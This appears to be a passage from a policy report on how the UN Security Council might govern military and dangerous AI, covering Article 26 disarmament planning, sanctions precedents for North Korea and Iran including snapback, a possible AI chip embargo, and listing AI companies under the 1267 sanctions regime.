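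The General Assembly then took over and created a Disarmament Commission. According to UNODA's *Disarmament Commission*, this body was under the Security Council and met only occasionally after 1959. In 1978 the Assembly rebuilt the system around its own committees and a separate negotiating conference in Geneva. Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 1* (2008) concludes that the failure to control atomic weapons turned the Council away from Article 26.

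Talks on military AI could stall for similar reasons. A country that believes it is ahead will want reliable checks before it accepts limits, and its rivals will want the limits first. The vetoes of the 1940s also show that a permanent member can block a plan before other governments can consider it.

### Costa Rica's attempt in 2008

Costa Rica, which has had no army since 1948, tried to revive Article 26 when it held the Council's presidency in November 2008. Costa Rican president Óscar Arias chaired an open debate on 19 November. World military spending had grown by 45 per cent in ten years, and Costa Rica wanted governments to spend more of that money on development. In its concept paper, it asked the Council to start considering "concrete and actionable proposals" and suggested that regional organisations help guarantee that states kept to agreed levels of military spending.

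The permanent members were reluctant. According to Security Council Report, they argued that disarmament now belonged mainly to the General Assembly, although they did not usually worry about encroaching on the Assembly's work. The organization suspected that they wanted to keep making their own decisions about weapons and perhaps to protect their arms exports. Some non-aligned members also hesitated, because their movement preferred to negotiate in a forum open to all states.

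At the debate, the United States praised voluntary arrangements and cited resolution 1540 as an example of what the Council could do. Russia asked for a stronger Military Staff Committee. Indonesia said the Council had not performed its legal function under Article 26, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Stresses Concern at Increasing Global Military Expenditures*. Indonesia also said the Council should not act as a legislature, the same objection it had raised to resolution 1540.

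The debate produced a presidential statement, S/PRST/2008/43, in which the Council expressed concern about rising military expenditure, urged states to devote "as many resources as possible" to development and supported national, regional and multilateral efforts to cut military spending. The statement uses Article 26's phrase about the "least diversion" of resources but does not name the article. It contains no plan, deadline or request to the Military Staff Committee. The United States evidently saw little risk in it, since the US State Department's *Cablegate* (2008) authorised the American mission to join the consensus.

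Urbina told reporters that the Council, "after almost 60 years, has retaken Article 26", Solar Daily reported. This was overstated, because the Council had discussed the article's subject without producing the plans it calls for. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation accuses the Council of ignoring one of its most important responsibilities, and PeaceLink's *Article 26* calls the provision a neglected instrument. The article's words "shall be responsible" support these campaigners, but the Charter sets no date for a plan, and no court can order the Council to write one.

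No government is known to have proposed an Article 26 plan for AI. The United Nations listed military uses of AI and the Council's potential role among the subjects of the Council's debate in September 2025. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that many speakers, including South Korea's president and Britain's deputy prime minister, wanted formal measures to control military AI. On 24 November 2026 Guterres told the Council that it had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. That duty is close to the purpose of Article 26, but on weapons he asked for a treaty.

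### What a plan for military AI could contain

A first plan could ask governments to accept four commitments:

1. A human being makes every decision to use nuclear weapons.
2. Governments notify each other of serious incidents involving military AI.
3. Governments register weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input.
4. Lawyers review each of these weapons before its first use, and a named commander is accountable for how it is used.

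Guterres supports the commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the presidents of the United States and China affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Human control of the decision would still leave a risk, because an AI system with no power to launch a missile might produce a false warning that persuades a president to launch one within minutes. The plan could therefore also ask that staff confirm any AI-generated warning with an independent source before they advise a leader to respond. Outsiders could not check this, because no nuclear power would open its command systems to inspection.

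Incident reports would be useful in a crisis. Pakistan's defence minister told the Council in 2025 that his country's conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another. If a drone malfunctioned in such a conflict and hit the wrong target, the other side might mistake the strike for deliberate escalation. Governments already have a directory of contacts for serious cyber incidents, and 121 states had nominated someone to it by January 2026, according to Security Council Report. Armed forces would not want to publish faults that an enemy could exploit, so a government could first warn only the states affected and send all members a less detailed account later.

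The obvious model for the third commitment is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly set up in 1991. Governments use it to report their imports and exports of major weapons, but reporting is voluntary and only 66 countries submitted reports in 2007. A register limited to trade would also miss autonomous weapons that a country builds for its own forces. Counting these weapons would be hard, since a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that chooses its own targets without visibly changing the aircraft. The register would have to record what a weapon can do, such as which targets it may attack and whether an operator can call it off, and other governments would mostly have to trust the entries.

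The fourth commitment would add the least, because a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons. The plan could therefore concentrate on getting governments to explain how they conduct these reviews.

When the General Assembly created the Atomic Energy Commission, it told the commission to work in stages, so that each success would build confidence for the next stage. A plan on AI could start with incident reports, which reveal relatively little about a country's forces, and add the register later. The Council would be wise to leave out punishments at first. Baruch considered them essential, but he was proposing that countries give up a weapon entirely, and a government that fails to report an incident does far less harm than one that breaks such a ban.

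### Is Article 26 a good route?

The main advantage of Article 26 is that it already gives the Council a mandate to plan such limits. The Council would not have to accuse anyone or show that military AI threatens the peace, which would be difficult because many armed forces use it lawfully. An Article 26 plan would also avoid most of the objections to Council legislation, since every government could refuse it. Indonesia's position in 2008 suggests that a state can oppose lawmaking by the Council and still want it to draw up plans under Article 26.

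The article's scope is a more serious problem because the Charter does not define "armaments". A drone that chooses its own targets is clearly an armament, but it is doubtful whether the term covers a language model that helps a defence ministry sort intelligence reports, and a hospital may use the same model. Guterres warned in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

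Baruch faced a similar difficulty with atomic energy. He proposed controlling the whole industry and continuing to revise the line between dangerous and harmless work. But the General Assembly had asked for proposals on atomic energy as a whole, while Article 26 mentions only armaments. An AI plan under Article 26 would therefore have to be limited to military uses. It could not cover a company that loses control of a civilian system, even a very dangerous one.

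The veto is an obstacle even though the plan would be voluntary. In 2008 the permanent members resisted a discussion that could have led to a proposal at most, and the United States has since rejected "centralized control" of AI by international bodies.

The General Assembly has already adopted resolutions on military AI, and a group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. Rival talks in the Council could give reluctant governments an excuse to delay. But the existing talks are slow, and the convention's members normally decide by consensus, so one government can hold up the rest. In September 2025 Guterres called for a ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons without human control, as SACPA's *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN* (2025) recorded. In late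 November 2026 he was still urging governments to open negotiations.

The Council could contribute most on nuclear command. The expert group deals with conventional weapons, whereas the Council's five permanent members are the five recognised nuclear powers, and their chiefs of staff make up the Military Staff Committee. Article 47 allows the committee to invite other UN members to take part, so it could include India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. A short plan could cover human control of nuclear launches and leave autonomous weapons to the wider forums. It would depend on unverified promises, but all nine nuclear-armed governments would have to accept or refuse the same text in public.

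## Could sanctions stop a state's dangerous AI programme?

Any government could refuse an Article 26 plan. The Council would probably turn to sanctions under Article 41 to press a government that would not give up a dangerous AI programme. The closest precedents are the sanctions it began imposing in 2006 over the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran.

### North Korea: from listed goods to a whole economy

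North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1718, which banned sales of heavy weapons, luxury goods, and listed nuclear and missile items to North Korea. It also imposed asset freezes and travel bans. After a second test in 2009, resolution 1874 widened the arms embargo and created a panel of experts.

These measures were meant to keep particular goods out of the weapons programme. When the tests continued, the Council targeted the economy that funded them.

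| Resolution | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 2270 (March 2016) | Restricted coal and iron exports; barred specialised training that could help the weapons programmes |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Capped coal exports at about $401 million or 7.5 million tonnes a year, whichever was lower; suspended most scientific and technical cooperation |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Banned coal exports completely |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Banned textile exports; restricted new work permits for North Koreans abroad; capped refined oil imports |
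| 2397 (December 2017) | Cut the refined oil cap to 500,000 barrels a year; ordered North Korean workers home within two years; banned sales of industrial machinery |

The ban on exporting machinery to North Korea already covers AI hardware. Resolution 2397 defines the banned machinery by chapters 84 and 85 of the international customs code, which include computers, chips and chipmaking machines. Every UN member therefore has a duty to keep AI chips out of North Korea.

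China and Russia voted for all these resolutions, but in May 2022 they vetoed an American draft that would have tightened the sanctions again. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts, which had been looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The sanctions have no expiry date, so they stayed in force, but the panel closed at the end of April.

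That October, eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) as a replacement outside the UN. Its September 2026 report concerns North Koreans working abroad, who should all have gone home by the end of 2019. The *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, which Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) published, puts their number at between 35,600 and 101,280, nearly all of them in China and Russia. It estimates that they earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025, most of which went to the North Korean state. About 10,000 new workers arrived in China between January 2025 and January 2026.

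The wide ranges show how hard it is to monitor a country from outside. According to MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team relies on open sources and on information from its own member governments, and cannot independently verify every media report it uses. It gave 35 countries advance notice of the findings and a chance to respond. But MSMT's eleven members are the United States and its partners. The UN panel's findings were harder for Beijing and Moscow to dismiss because the panel had included Chinese and Russian experts.

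The eleven governments want the Council to bring the panel back. In late October 2026, they and the European Union reaffirmed their support for enforcing the sanctions. North Korea replied that pressure would not change its position as a nuclear weapons state, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

### Iran: sanctions as something to trade

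The Security Council never cut off most of Iran's ordinary trade, though it later did this to North Korea. Resolution 1737 of December 2006 banned supplies for uranium enrichment and missile development, and froze the assets of people and companies involved. Three more rounds of sanctions followed. The last, resolution 1929 of June 2010, banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran and created a panel of experts.

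In July 2015 Iran agreed with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in resolution 2231. The US ambassador said that Iran would remove two thirds of its centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and 98 per cent of its enriched uranium (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

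Iran still needed some sensitive goods for lawful purposes, so resolution 2231 created a procurement channel. A government that wanted to allow a sale sent a proposal to the Council, and a working group of the nuclear deal's participants reviewed it. If the group recommended approval, the sale could go ahead unless the Council adopted a resolution against it within five working days. A similar channel could let hospitals and universities in a country under an AI embargo buy chips, with checks on how the chips were used.

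### How snapback reverses the veto

The United States and its European allies would not have suspended the sanctions if Russia or China could veto their return. The negotiators therefore wrote in a procedure known as snapback, which Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains in detail:

1. A participant that believes another is in "significant non-performance" of the deal takes the complaint to a dispute process, which has up to 35 days to resolve it.
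2. If the dispute continues, the participant may notify the Security Council. This starts a 30-day clock.
3. Any Council member may then propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody has done so within ten days, the Council's president must.
4. The Council votes on that draft, which needs nine votes and no veto.
5. If the draft fails, the old sanctions return at the end of the 30 days without another vote.

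A member that wants to reimpose sanctions must normally win a Security Council vote, which any permanent member can veto. Under snapback, the Council votes on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto reimposes them. France could have ended sanctions relief even if the other fourteen members had wanted it to continue.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025, citing a stock of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit and inspectors' loss of access. On 19 September the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief failed without a veto, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend resolution 2231 by six months failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

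Russia and China deny that the UN sanctions on Iran have been restored. Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (RFE/RL, 2025). Russia argues that the three European governments did not complete the dispute process first. Iran adds that those governments had lost the right to use the snapback clause by breaking their own promises under the deal, and China and Russia have supported its objections. The British ambassador replied that the clause requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

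The British reading is closer to the wording of resolution 2231, although the Council has not always followed it strictly. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most members dismissed the attempt because the country had left the deal two years earlier, even though the resolution still named it as a participant. The Europeans had a better claim because they never left the deal. Russia's complaint about the dispute process has some basis, since the Europeans began that process in January 2020 and then suspended it.

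Governments also disagree over resolution 2231's expiry. China, Russia and Iran say that the whole Iranian nuclear file closed on 18 October 2025. The European governments say that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired, as Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains.

### What returned and what did not

Snapback restored the legal duties to sanction Iran, but it could not make the Council's enforcement bodies work. The old sanctions committee formally returned without a chair. Guterres proposed members for its panel of experts, but the Council never approved them, according to AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

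In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that they lost the procedural vote 11 to 2, with two abstentions. The panel's mandate, unlike the committee's, had a fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*), so extending it required a new resolution. On 17 September 2026 the United States proposed a one-year extension. Eleven members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it.

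According to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*, the United States has since promised to set up a monitoring panel with other countries, much like the one for North Korea, but its ambassador did not explain how it would work. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that he also accused Russia of sending fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. If he is right, Russia is breaking an arms embargo it has a duty to enforce.

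By November 2026 neither side had changed its position. Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026) reported that the G7 governments had promised to keep applying the restored sanctions. The same month, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the claim to have revived the old resolutions had no legal basis, according to the Iranian state broadcaster, IRIB News (2026).

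A resolution on AI could avoid part of this problem by giving its expert panel no expiry date and naming the first members in the text. Replacing those members would still require agreement.

### Would the permanent members accept snapback again?

Both sides gained from the clause in 2015. The United States could offer sanctions relief without needing Russia's consent to reverse it. Russia and China won an end to sanctions they disliked, and the clause applied to one country for ten years. Russia's ambassador praised the deal's "reliable filters" for settling disagreements, which suggests he expected the dispute process to resolve most complaints before they reached the Council.

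Russia and China now believe that Western governments bypassed those filters. They would probably accept another snapback clause only with stricter conditions, such as a finding by an independent technical body or a joint request from two or three governments. The United States might resist both conditions, since each would make sanctions less certain to return. Even so, a government that wants sanctions lifted may have to offer some version of snapback, because Western governments have little reason to lift sanctions they might never be able to restore.

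Snapback would also help only at a late stage, because it restores sanctions that the Council has already adopted, and the Council has adopted none on AI. Members could try to write new sanctions that stayed suspended until someone reported a breach. But the permanent members would then have to approve penalties before any crisis, and none would agree if its own AI programme could be the target.

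### Have UN sanctions worked?

North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests after resolution 1718, the last in September 2017, so the sanctions failed to stop its programme. They did put the country under pressure. South Korea's trade agency estimated that the North's exports fell by 86 per cent in 2018, after the broadest bans took effect. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea offered to dismantle facilities at its main nuclear site in return for relief from five resolutions adopted in 2016 and 2017. The talks collapsed, but the offer shows that these later sanctions mattered to its leaders, though not that more pressure would have made them give up their weapons.

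Iran is the more encouraging case, though analysts disagree about why it made concessions between 2013 and 2015. Supporters of sanctions point out that Iran's crude oil exports had fallen by more than half since 2011, and that Hassan Rouhani won the 2013 presidential election after promising to seek sanctions relief. However, most of that damage came from American banking sanctions and a European oil embargo, which the Security Council had not ordered. The UN sanctions probably helped indirectly by making it easier for other governments to join in pressuring Iran.

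Others give more credit to an American concession. The United States had long insisted that Iran stop enriching uranium, but in secret talks in Oman it signalled that it could accept limited enrichment. Those talks began before Rouhani's election, so his victory cannot be the whole explanation. Iran had also expanded from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. This gave it something valuable to trade, but also shows how little the sanctions had slowed its programme. Most likely, economic pressure gave Iran a reason to bargain and the American concession gave it an offer it could accept.

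The deal then limited Iran's programme until the United States withdrew in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. A government deciding whether to close an AI programme would have good reason to ask how long any promised sanctions relief would last. It is too early to judge the sanctions that returned in 2025, because their effect cannot be separated from that of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran.

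The broadest evidence comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a network of more than fifty researchers and practitioners. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho published its results in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016). The researchers studied 23 UN sanctions regimes since 1991 and divided them into 63 episodes, because the Council's aims and measures often changed over time. For each episode they asked whether sanctions had achieved any of three purposes:

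- **Coercing** the target to change its behaviour worked in about 10 per cent of episodes.
- **Constraining** the target, by making a forbidden activity harder or more expensive, worked in a little over a quarter.
- **Signalling** that the target had broken an international norm also worked in a little over a quarter.

An episode counted as a success only if the outcome was good and UN sanctions had contributed substantially to it. Both parts of this test rely on expert judgment. The Council nearly always combined sanctions with other measures, such as diplomacy, national sanctions or force, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened without the UN sanctions. The percentages should therefore be read as rough comparisons. They suggest the Council would be more likely to slow a state's AI programme than to persuade the state to end it.

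### What an AI embargo could cover

An embargo on a state's AI programme could include five kinds of ban, most of which have some precedent.

| Banned supply | Nearest UN precedent | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Electronics ban on North Korea | Smuggling through third countries |
| Chipmaking tools | Bans on enrichment equipment for Iran | Older machines already in the country |
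| Cloud access | Asset freezes that cover internet hosting | Front companies that rent data centres abroad |
| Model weights | Bans on transferring weapons technology | Published models and theft |
| Specialist training | Ban on teaching North Koreans certain subjects | Online courses and published research |

Sanctions would best start with advanced chips because so few companies can make them. By most estimates, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the lithography machines used to print the finest patterns on them. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all the high-speed memory that AI chips need. A handful of governments could therefore stop most of the supply. ASML's machines need regular servicing, so a ban on spare parts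 and visiting engineers would gradually reduce chip production even in a country that already had the machines.

Model weights offer no comparable point of control because they are so easy to copy. A thief who steals a thousand chips cannot copy them, and needs a building, a great deal of electricity and replacements when they fail. A ban on weights would still be useful against a company that knowingly sold a private model to the target state, but not against published models.

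AI chips are small enough to smuggle. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on indirect evidence. Court cases give firmer but much smaller figures. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China and elsewhere, partly by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

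Whether leaks on this scale would defeat an embargo depends on what the target state wants to build. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips, and smugglers could plausibly supply that many. The leading developers now use far larger clusters, which would be much harder to build in secret. An embargo might therefore keep a state from matching the leading developers without stopping it from building a system that could do serious harm. The embargo would also work slowly, because chips already in the country would keep running for years.

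A state could avoid smuggling chips by renting them abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and used rented servers there to train AI models. No chips crossed a border illegally. A UN embargo would have to forbid cloud companies from serving the target state and anyone acting for it, and require them to check who their large customers really are.

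A ban on teaching AI to a state's nationals would have a direct precedent. Resolution 2270 lists "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences" among the subjects that states must not teach North Koreans if the knowledge could help North Korea's weapons programmes. But such bans can lead to discrimination. After the Council called on states to prevent the specialised training of Iranians in sensitive subjects, the Netherlands barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear courses and facilities, which the Dutch Supreme Court ruled unlawful in 2012. A ban on teaching AI would raise the same problem on a larger scale, since far more people study machine learning than nuclear engineering. A rule based on whether someone works for the sanctioned programme would be fairer than one based on nationality.

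In resolution 1887 of 2009, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Security Council encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear equipment if the buyer broke its inspection agreement. Governments could attach the same condition to large chip sales. A buyer that had turned hostile would be unlikely to return the chips, so the condition would work better if manufacturers could also confirm the chips' location or disable them remotely.

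### National export controls compared with a UN ban

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chipmaking tools. American rules also reach many chips made abroad with American technology. These controls have two advantages over a UN ban. No foreign government can veto them, and officials can change the technical limits when companies design new chips to get around them. A UN sanctions committee, working by consensus, would struggle to update its list as quickly. When the Council sanctioned North Korea in 2006, it avoided much of the work of writing a list by adopting ones that nuclear and missile exporters had already agreed on. No list of AI chips has comparable support.

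A UN ban would be more stable than a national one. In December 2025 President Trump reversed an American restriction by himself when he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. Lifting a Council ban that had no end date would require nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. This would also make the ban harder to undo if it turned out to be a mistake.

Council sanctions would differ most from American export controls in who must comply. Countries that smugglers move chips through may see enforcing American controls as Washington's job, but a Council decision would oblige them to stop the trade under their own law. It would also bind China, whose companies design and make their own AI chips and could otherwise replace American suppliers. China's compliance would matter more as its chips improved. But governments don't always comply, even with measures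 they voted for. China and Russia both voted to send North Korean workers home by 2019, and tens of thousands are still in the two countries.

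## Could the Council sanction AI companies and individuals?

The Council can also order every state to freeze the assets of a named person or company, which would be its most direct way of acting against an AI developer. Its most elaborate system for such sanctions began with resolution 1267 of October 1999, which targeted the Taliban. The Council soon extended the system to al-Qaida and later to Islamic State (ISIL).

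### How a name gets onto the list

Any UN member may propose a name to the sanctions committee. Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), the proposal goes through these steps:

1. The proposing government first asks the country where the person lives, or where the company is registered, for more information, if it can.
2. It submits a form that identifies the target and a "statement of case". The statement explains how the target meets the listing criteria and what kind of evidence supports this, such as intelligence, court records or an admission. The government may mark parts of it as confidential.
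3. Committee members have ten full working days to object. If nobody does, the name goes on the list.
4. A member that wants more time can place a hold for up to six months, with a possible extension of three. If no member has objected by then, the name goes on the list.
5. The committee publishes a summary of its reasons, and the UN notifies the target's home country, which must try to inform the target.

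A single objection stops a listing in the committee, though a member can then take the proposal to the Council itself.

Once a name is on the list, every state must freeze the target's assets and keep weapons from it. States must also prevent their nationals and anyone on their territory from making funds or economic resources available to the target. If the target is a person, states must bar them from entry and transit. The UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2024), the American draft that became resolution 2734, contains the current terms. In practice, governments pass the list to banks, which check their customers against it. The Council complained in the same text that too few states report on what they have done.

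New listings have become rare. France told the Council in February 2026 that the committee had added only one name in three years, according to Security Council Report. The committee added two Iraqis the following month over their alleged role in Islamic State's finances. China and Pakistan want the Balochistan Liberation Army listed, but France, the United Kingdom and the United States have reportedly delayed this with a hold, saying that too little evidence links the group to Islamic State or al-Qaida.

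### Companies on the weapons lists

The lists for North Korea and Iran contain more ordinary businesses. A company can be listed for supporting a banned weapons programme, even if it has no link to terrorists. The Council also wrote many names into the resolutions themselves instead of leaving them to a committee. In resolution 1747 of 2007 it listed Bank Sepah, an Iranian state bank with ordinary depositors, for supporting the missile industry.

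In March 2018 the North Korea committee listed 21 shipping and trading companies, some based in Hong Kong and mainland China. It also listed a Taiwanese businessman accused of arranging exports of North Korean coal. They could be listed without having handled a weapon. A chip smuggler, or a cloud company that knowingly served a banned AI programme, would fit the same pattern.

### What the European courts decided

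The committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001 as a suspected supporter of al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets. He was shown no evidence against him and had no independent UN body to appeal to. In 2005 a lower EU court declined to review the freeze fully, because doing so would have meant indirectly reviewing the Council's decision.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. It held that it was reviewing an EU regulation and not a UN resolution, and that the regulation had to respect fundamental rights even though it carried out a Council decision. The EU had breached Kadi's rights to defend himself, to effective judicial review and to property. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct these faults.

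The European Commission sent Kadi the UN's summary of reasons, considered his reply and listed him again that November. In 2010 the EU's General Court annulled the second freeze too. As Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* recounts, the judges thought the limited review the Commission wanted would be a "simulacrum" of judicial protection. They also found that the UN's delisting procedure lacked minimum judicial guarantees.

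The Court of Justice dismissed the appeals on 18 July 2013, for different reasons. Kadi's law firm, Carter-Ruck, explains that the Court accepted the UN summary as an adequate statement of reasons but found no evidence for the allegations in it. According to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), the Commission had no evidence to disclose because it had only the summary.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013) also explains how to handle secret evidence. An authority that cannot safely show evidence to the listed person must show it to the court, which decides whether the secrecy is justified and whether a summary would be enough. If the authority withholds the evidence from the court too, the judges must decide the case without it.

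By then the UN had already removed Kadi from its list, in October 2012. Kadi also challenged a separate American listing, but a US federal court upheld it that year. An AI company might likewise win its case in the EU courts but remain under US sanctions.

In 2012, the European Court of Human Rights decided a case about the travel ban brought by Youssef Nada, an elderly businessman with Italian and Egyptian citizenship. Nada lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Swiss territory. After the UN listed him in 2001, Switzerland stopped letting him cross its territory freely, so for years he could hardly leave the enclave. Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation in 2005 because the accusations were unfounded, but he stayed on the list until 2009. The Court found that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life and his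 right to an effective remedy. It reasoned that Switzerland had some freedom, though limited, in how it applied the ban, and had not used it to adapt the ban to his situation.

Al-Dulimi's 2016 case is the closest of the three to a case involving an AI company, because one of the applicants was a business. The UN had listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi as the former finance chief of Saddam Hussein's secret services, together with Montana Management, a Panamanian company he ran. Resolution 1483 of 2003 required states to freeze the assets of those listed and transfer them to a development fund for Iraq. The Swiss courts checked that both names were on the list but refused to consider whether they should be.

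The European Court of Human Rights held, by 15 votes to 2, that Switzerland had denied the applicants a fair hearing. The court presumed that the Council does not intend states to violate human rights unless it says so clearly. Nothing in resolution 1483 expressly barred judicial review, so the Swiss courts should at least have made sure that the listings were not arbitrary.

This reading spared the judges from deciding whether Article 103 would override the right to a hearing. The Council could make courts decide that question by explicitly forbidding judicial review. That would be unwise, because the EU court's position in Kadi's case does not depend on the resolution's wording, and governments would face Council orders that their own courts might refuse to apply.

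### The Ombudsperson and the focal point

The 2008 judgment gave the Council a practical reason to improve its procedure, because it needed European governments to keep enforcing the list. In resolution 1904 of December 2009, the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal from what is now the Islamic State and al-Qaida list. By early 2011 the first Ombudsperson, the Canadian lawyer Kimberly Prost, had received seven requests and accepted six for investigation, according to UN News' *Security Council stresses need for due process in Al-Qaida sanctions regime* (2011).

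At first, any committee member could keep a name on the list. The Council changed this in resolution 1989 of June 2011. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions now end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. A member that disagrees can have the question sent to the Council, which then has another 60 days to decide. A permanent member could presumably veto the removal there, but no such case is known. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays on the list.

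The Ombudsperson spends four months collecting information from governments and two months in dialogue with the petitioner, and can extend each stage by up to two months. Including the committee's 30 days and the 60-day wait, a contested request can take nine to thirteen months, not counting translation.

By September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions, according to *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024). Of the 102 that had completed the process, 71 succeeded and 31 failed. This success rate of about 70 per cent suggests that the list contained many people who no longer belonged on it. It does not show that their original listings were wrong, because the Ombudsperson considers the petitioner's situation at the time of the review.

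Businesses have benefited less in recent years. The process had removed 28 entities by 2024, the same number the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2016) reported eight years earlier. The office also depends on governments for evidence. It had 22 standing arrangements for access to classified information, but in the two cases it completed in mid-2024, seven states did not answer its requests. Its mandate expires in June 2027 unless the Council renews it.

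People and companies on the Council's other sanctions lists, including those for North Korea and the Taliban, have only a focal point in the UN Secretariat to handle their requests for removal. The Council created this office in December 2006, mainly to pass requests to the governments concerned. In 2024, resolution 2744 strengthened the focal point's role for every sanctions committee except the one for Islamic State and al-Qaida, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024). The focal point can now gather information and talk to petitioners, but it does not recommend an outcome, and removal still requires consensus in the relevant committee.

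The Council has probably limited the Ombudsperson to one list because most of the court challenges that embarrassed it concerned that list. Another likely reason is that the permanent members use the other lists to bargain with governments and want to decide for themselves when names come off. Without a special provision, a company on a new AI list could request removal only through the focal point.

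### A company that sells to a terrorist group

Suppose that Veldmark, a fictional AI company, sells a copy of a model without safety restrictions to an affiliate of Islamic State, which uses it to choose targets. Veldmark also sells ordinary software to thousands of customers, including hospitals. This use of AI by terrorists is realistic because, according to Security Council Report, the Secretary-General's July 2026 report refers to investigations that found terrorists using AI to select targets and evade the police.

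The existing criteria would cover the sale, because they include supplying arms and "otherwise supporting" the group. They do not expressly require Veldmark to have known who the buyer was. But a listing that ignored this question would be hard to defend if the group had used a convincing front company. A good statement of case would therefore include:

- the contract and payment records
- proof that the buyer was acting for the affiliate
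- messages showing that Veldmark's staff knew this or ignored obvious warnings
- technical evidence that the group's copy came from this sale and not from a theft or a published model.

The buyer's identity would probably be the hardest part to prove publicly, since the evidence might come from an informant or intercepted messages. Committee members who distrusted the proposing government could place a hold on the listing. If the listing went through and Veldmark sued in the EU, the EU would have to defend the freeze with whatever evidence it had received, which in Kadi's case was none. The proposing government should therefore build as much of the case as possible on bank records and other documents it can disclose.

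Listing Veldmark would also affect its customers and suppliers. A customer who paid a subscription fee would be giving funds to a listed company. Cloud providers would have to stop renting servers to Veldmark, because the freeze extends to internet hosting. A hospital that uses Veldmark's software could lose access to it within days.

Something similar happened to Al-Barakaat, Somalia's largest money-transfer network, which also provided telephone and internet services. The United States and the UN listed it in November 2001, and many Somali families lost the channel their relatives abroad used to send them money. Staff of the 9/11 Commission later reported that investigators had not substantiated the claim that it funded al-Qaida. Al-Barakaat's Swedish branch won its case alongside Kadi in 2008.

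The exemptions would help Veldmark more than its customers. A government can release frozen money for rent, taxes, insurance, utilities and legal fees unless the committee refuses within three working days. Extraordinary expenses need the committee's approval. A separate exemption for humanitarian work mainly covers the UN and recognised aid organisations, so an ordinary hospital might not qualify. The committee could approve extraordinary expenses to keep essential services running while customers found another supplier, but a transition period of, say, 90 days written into the listing would be better.

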